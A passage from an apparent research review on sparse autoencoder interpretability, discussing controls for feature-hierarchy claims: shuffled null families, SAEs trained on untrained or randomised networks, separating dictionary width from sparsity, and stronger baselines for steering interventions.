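The prediction was that families with a lower threshold would have dictionary directions that match the parent better than they match the children. The measure was chosen on one set of families, then applied unchanged to new ones. After controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and this measure was −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. The children were then replaced with words from other families 500 times, and no replacement gave a result as strong.

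Their first attempt shows why such controls are necessary. They had preregistered a different measure, the share of a family's words with the same strongest latent. Its correlation with the predicted threshold was +0.41, the opposite of what they had predicted, because both quantities depend on family size. Even if every word has a different strongest latent, the share is 25% in a family of four and 10% in a family of ten. The predicted threshold, which used family size in place of k, is also higher for small families. This produces a positive correlation whatever the SAE has learned, and the correlation almost vanished once the researchers controlled for size.

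The random families are still not a perfect null. They match the real ones in size where possible, but not in word frequency, WordNet depth and spelling similarity all at once. The original measure failed because of one such difference, so another could matter too.

Shuffling also helps check whether dictionaries agree. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a latent from one SAE for a vision model has the same effect as removing its match from an SAE trained from another random seed. Depending on the setting, 54, 230 or 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 randomly matched pairs did. Random matches therefore almost never pass, but many good matches also fail. A similar test for hierarchies would check whether a parent and child in one SAE match a parent and child in another, and compare the result with random matches. Peng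 and colleagues found that many individual latents persist across widths and datasets, but a parent-child link persists only if both latents do and their relation stays the same.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling leaves the dictionary unchanged, so it can't show whether the model's training created the structure. Training an SAE on an untrained network can help test this, because any hierarchy in the resulting dictionary must come from the text, the network's architecture or the SAE itself. Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE's latents were much less interpretable when it was trained on a one-layer model whose weights had been shuffled than when it was trained on the original model. This difference is less clear in larger models.

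Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The study's earlier title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They compared each trained model with three untrained versions:

- the model's initial weights, before any training
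- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- random weights, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output

In another control, the trained model received new random noise for every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

A language model scored 100 latents from each SAE by describing them and then judging which highlighted tokens fitted each description. Latents from the trained and untrained models had similar scores in many settings, especially among the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance. But in later layers, latents from the trained models activated on a wider range of tokens, while those from the untrained models still activated mostly on one or a few.

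Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse in a way that random layers preserve or even strengthen. They conclude that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing. Part of the evidence for the hierarchical view is that the fragments of a split feature are easy to describe. This adds little support if an untrained network also gives latents that are easy to describe.

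The study didn't count parent–child links, so it doesn't show how many an untrained network would produce. Anyone who runs that test will have to choose the untrained network carefully. A network that keeps its trained embeddings may already contain some hierarchy, because Park and colleagues found that the geometry of a trained model's output embeddings reflects WordNet categories. If the embeddings are random too, "dog" and "labrador" start out unrelated, but attention layers still mix information from earlier tokens into each activation vector, so some of the nesting in the text could survive. A fully random network therefore tests whether training added a hierarchy, not whether the data have one.

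A lower link count in the untrained network could also mislead. Latents that fire on only one token can rarely be parents, so the trained model might have more links just because its latents are broader. A fair comparison would match latents on firing rate and on the number of distinct tokens they respond to.

Another control leaves the model unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues tested three versions on activations from Gemma 2 2B. They fixed the latents' directions at random values, fixed the encoder at random values, or let each direction move only as long as its similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on several standard measures. For example, its interpretability score with the BatchTopK design was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training.

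That version is less random than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. In one comparison, fixing the directions completely lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. The fixed version is the more useful null for hierarchies because its directions can't cluster by meaning. If links are equally common there, they can't depend on similar directions.

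### Changing width and sparsity one at a time

Splitting is supposed to be an effect of width, but many experiments change sparsity at the same time. Peng and colleagues found that whether a parent disappeared in their mid-sized dictionaries depended on how many latents could be active. Separating the two causes requires training SAEs at several widths for each level of sparsity, with several random seeds for each combination.

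Sparsity can change with dictionary width even when the L1 penalty weight is fixed. In Plascencia's experiment, going from 256 to 512 latents with a penalty weight of 0.001 raised the number of active latents from about 78 to 120. The improvement in similarity between those settings therefore can't be due to width alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this with a controller that raises the penalty weight during training when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are.

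Even a complete grid doesn't control for firing rate. At constant L0, the average latent in a wider dictionary fires less often. To match the average firing rate of a dictionary with 4,096 latents and 32 active, one with 131,072 latents would need 1,024 active. The lower rate makes the average latent look more specific and changes the coverage expected by chance, so each combination of width and sparsity needs its own shuffled baseline.

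Relaxing sparsity can also make a parent seem recovered when it isn't. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing more active latents made latents fire on more of the inputs where their feature was present, but also on more inputs where it was absent. For example, a "dog" latent might start firing on labradors again, but also on cats and furniture. Its coverage of labradors would then rise without the parent returning. Researchers should report coverage together with the share of the parent's activations that are correct, or use an F1 score.

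### Controls for interventions

Interventions need a stronger control than random directions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added their parent directions to Pythia-160M's layer 6 activations and measured the change in the model's preference for words naming the parent category. The median change was +0.052 with the parent direction, −0.047 with that direction reversed, and almost exactly zero with a random direction. By the usual standard, this would count as a successful intervention on the parent.

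But adding a child's direction had the same effect, +0.052. If a child's direction were made of equal, perpendicular parts for the parent and for itself, a push along it would include only 71% as much of the parent component as an equal push along the parent's direction. The equal effect therefore suggests that the measured parent and child directions were mostly the same, and the researchers accept that the result shows an effect of the family as a whole, not of a separate parent. A sharper control would add only the child's offset from its parent, which should leave the preference for "dog" over "cat" unchanged if the model represents parent and child separately.
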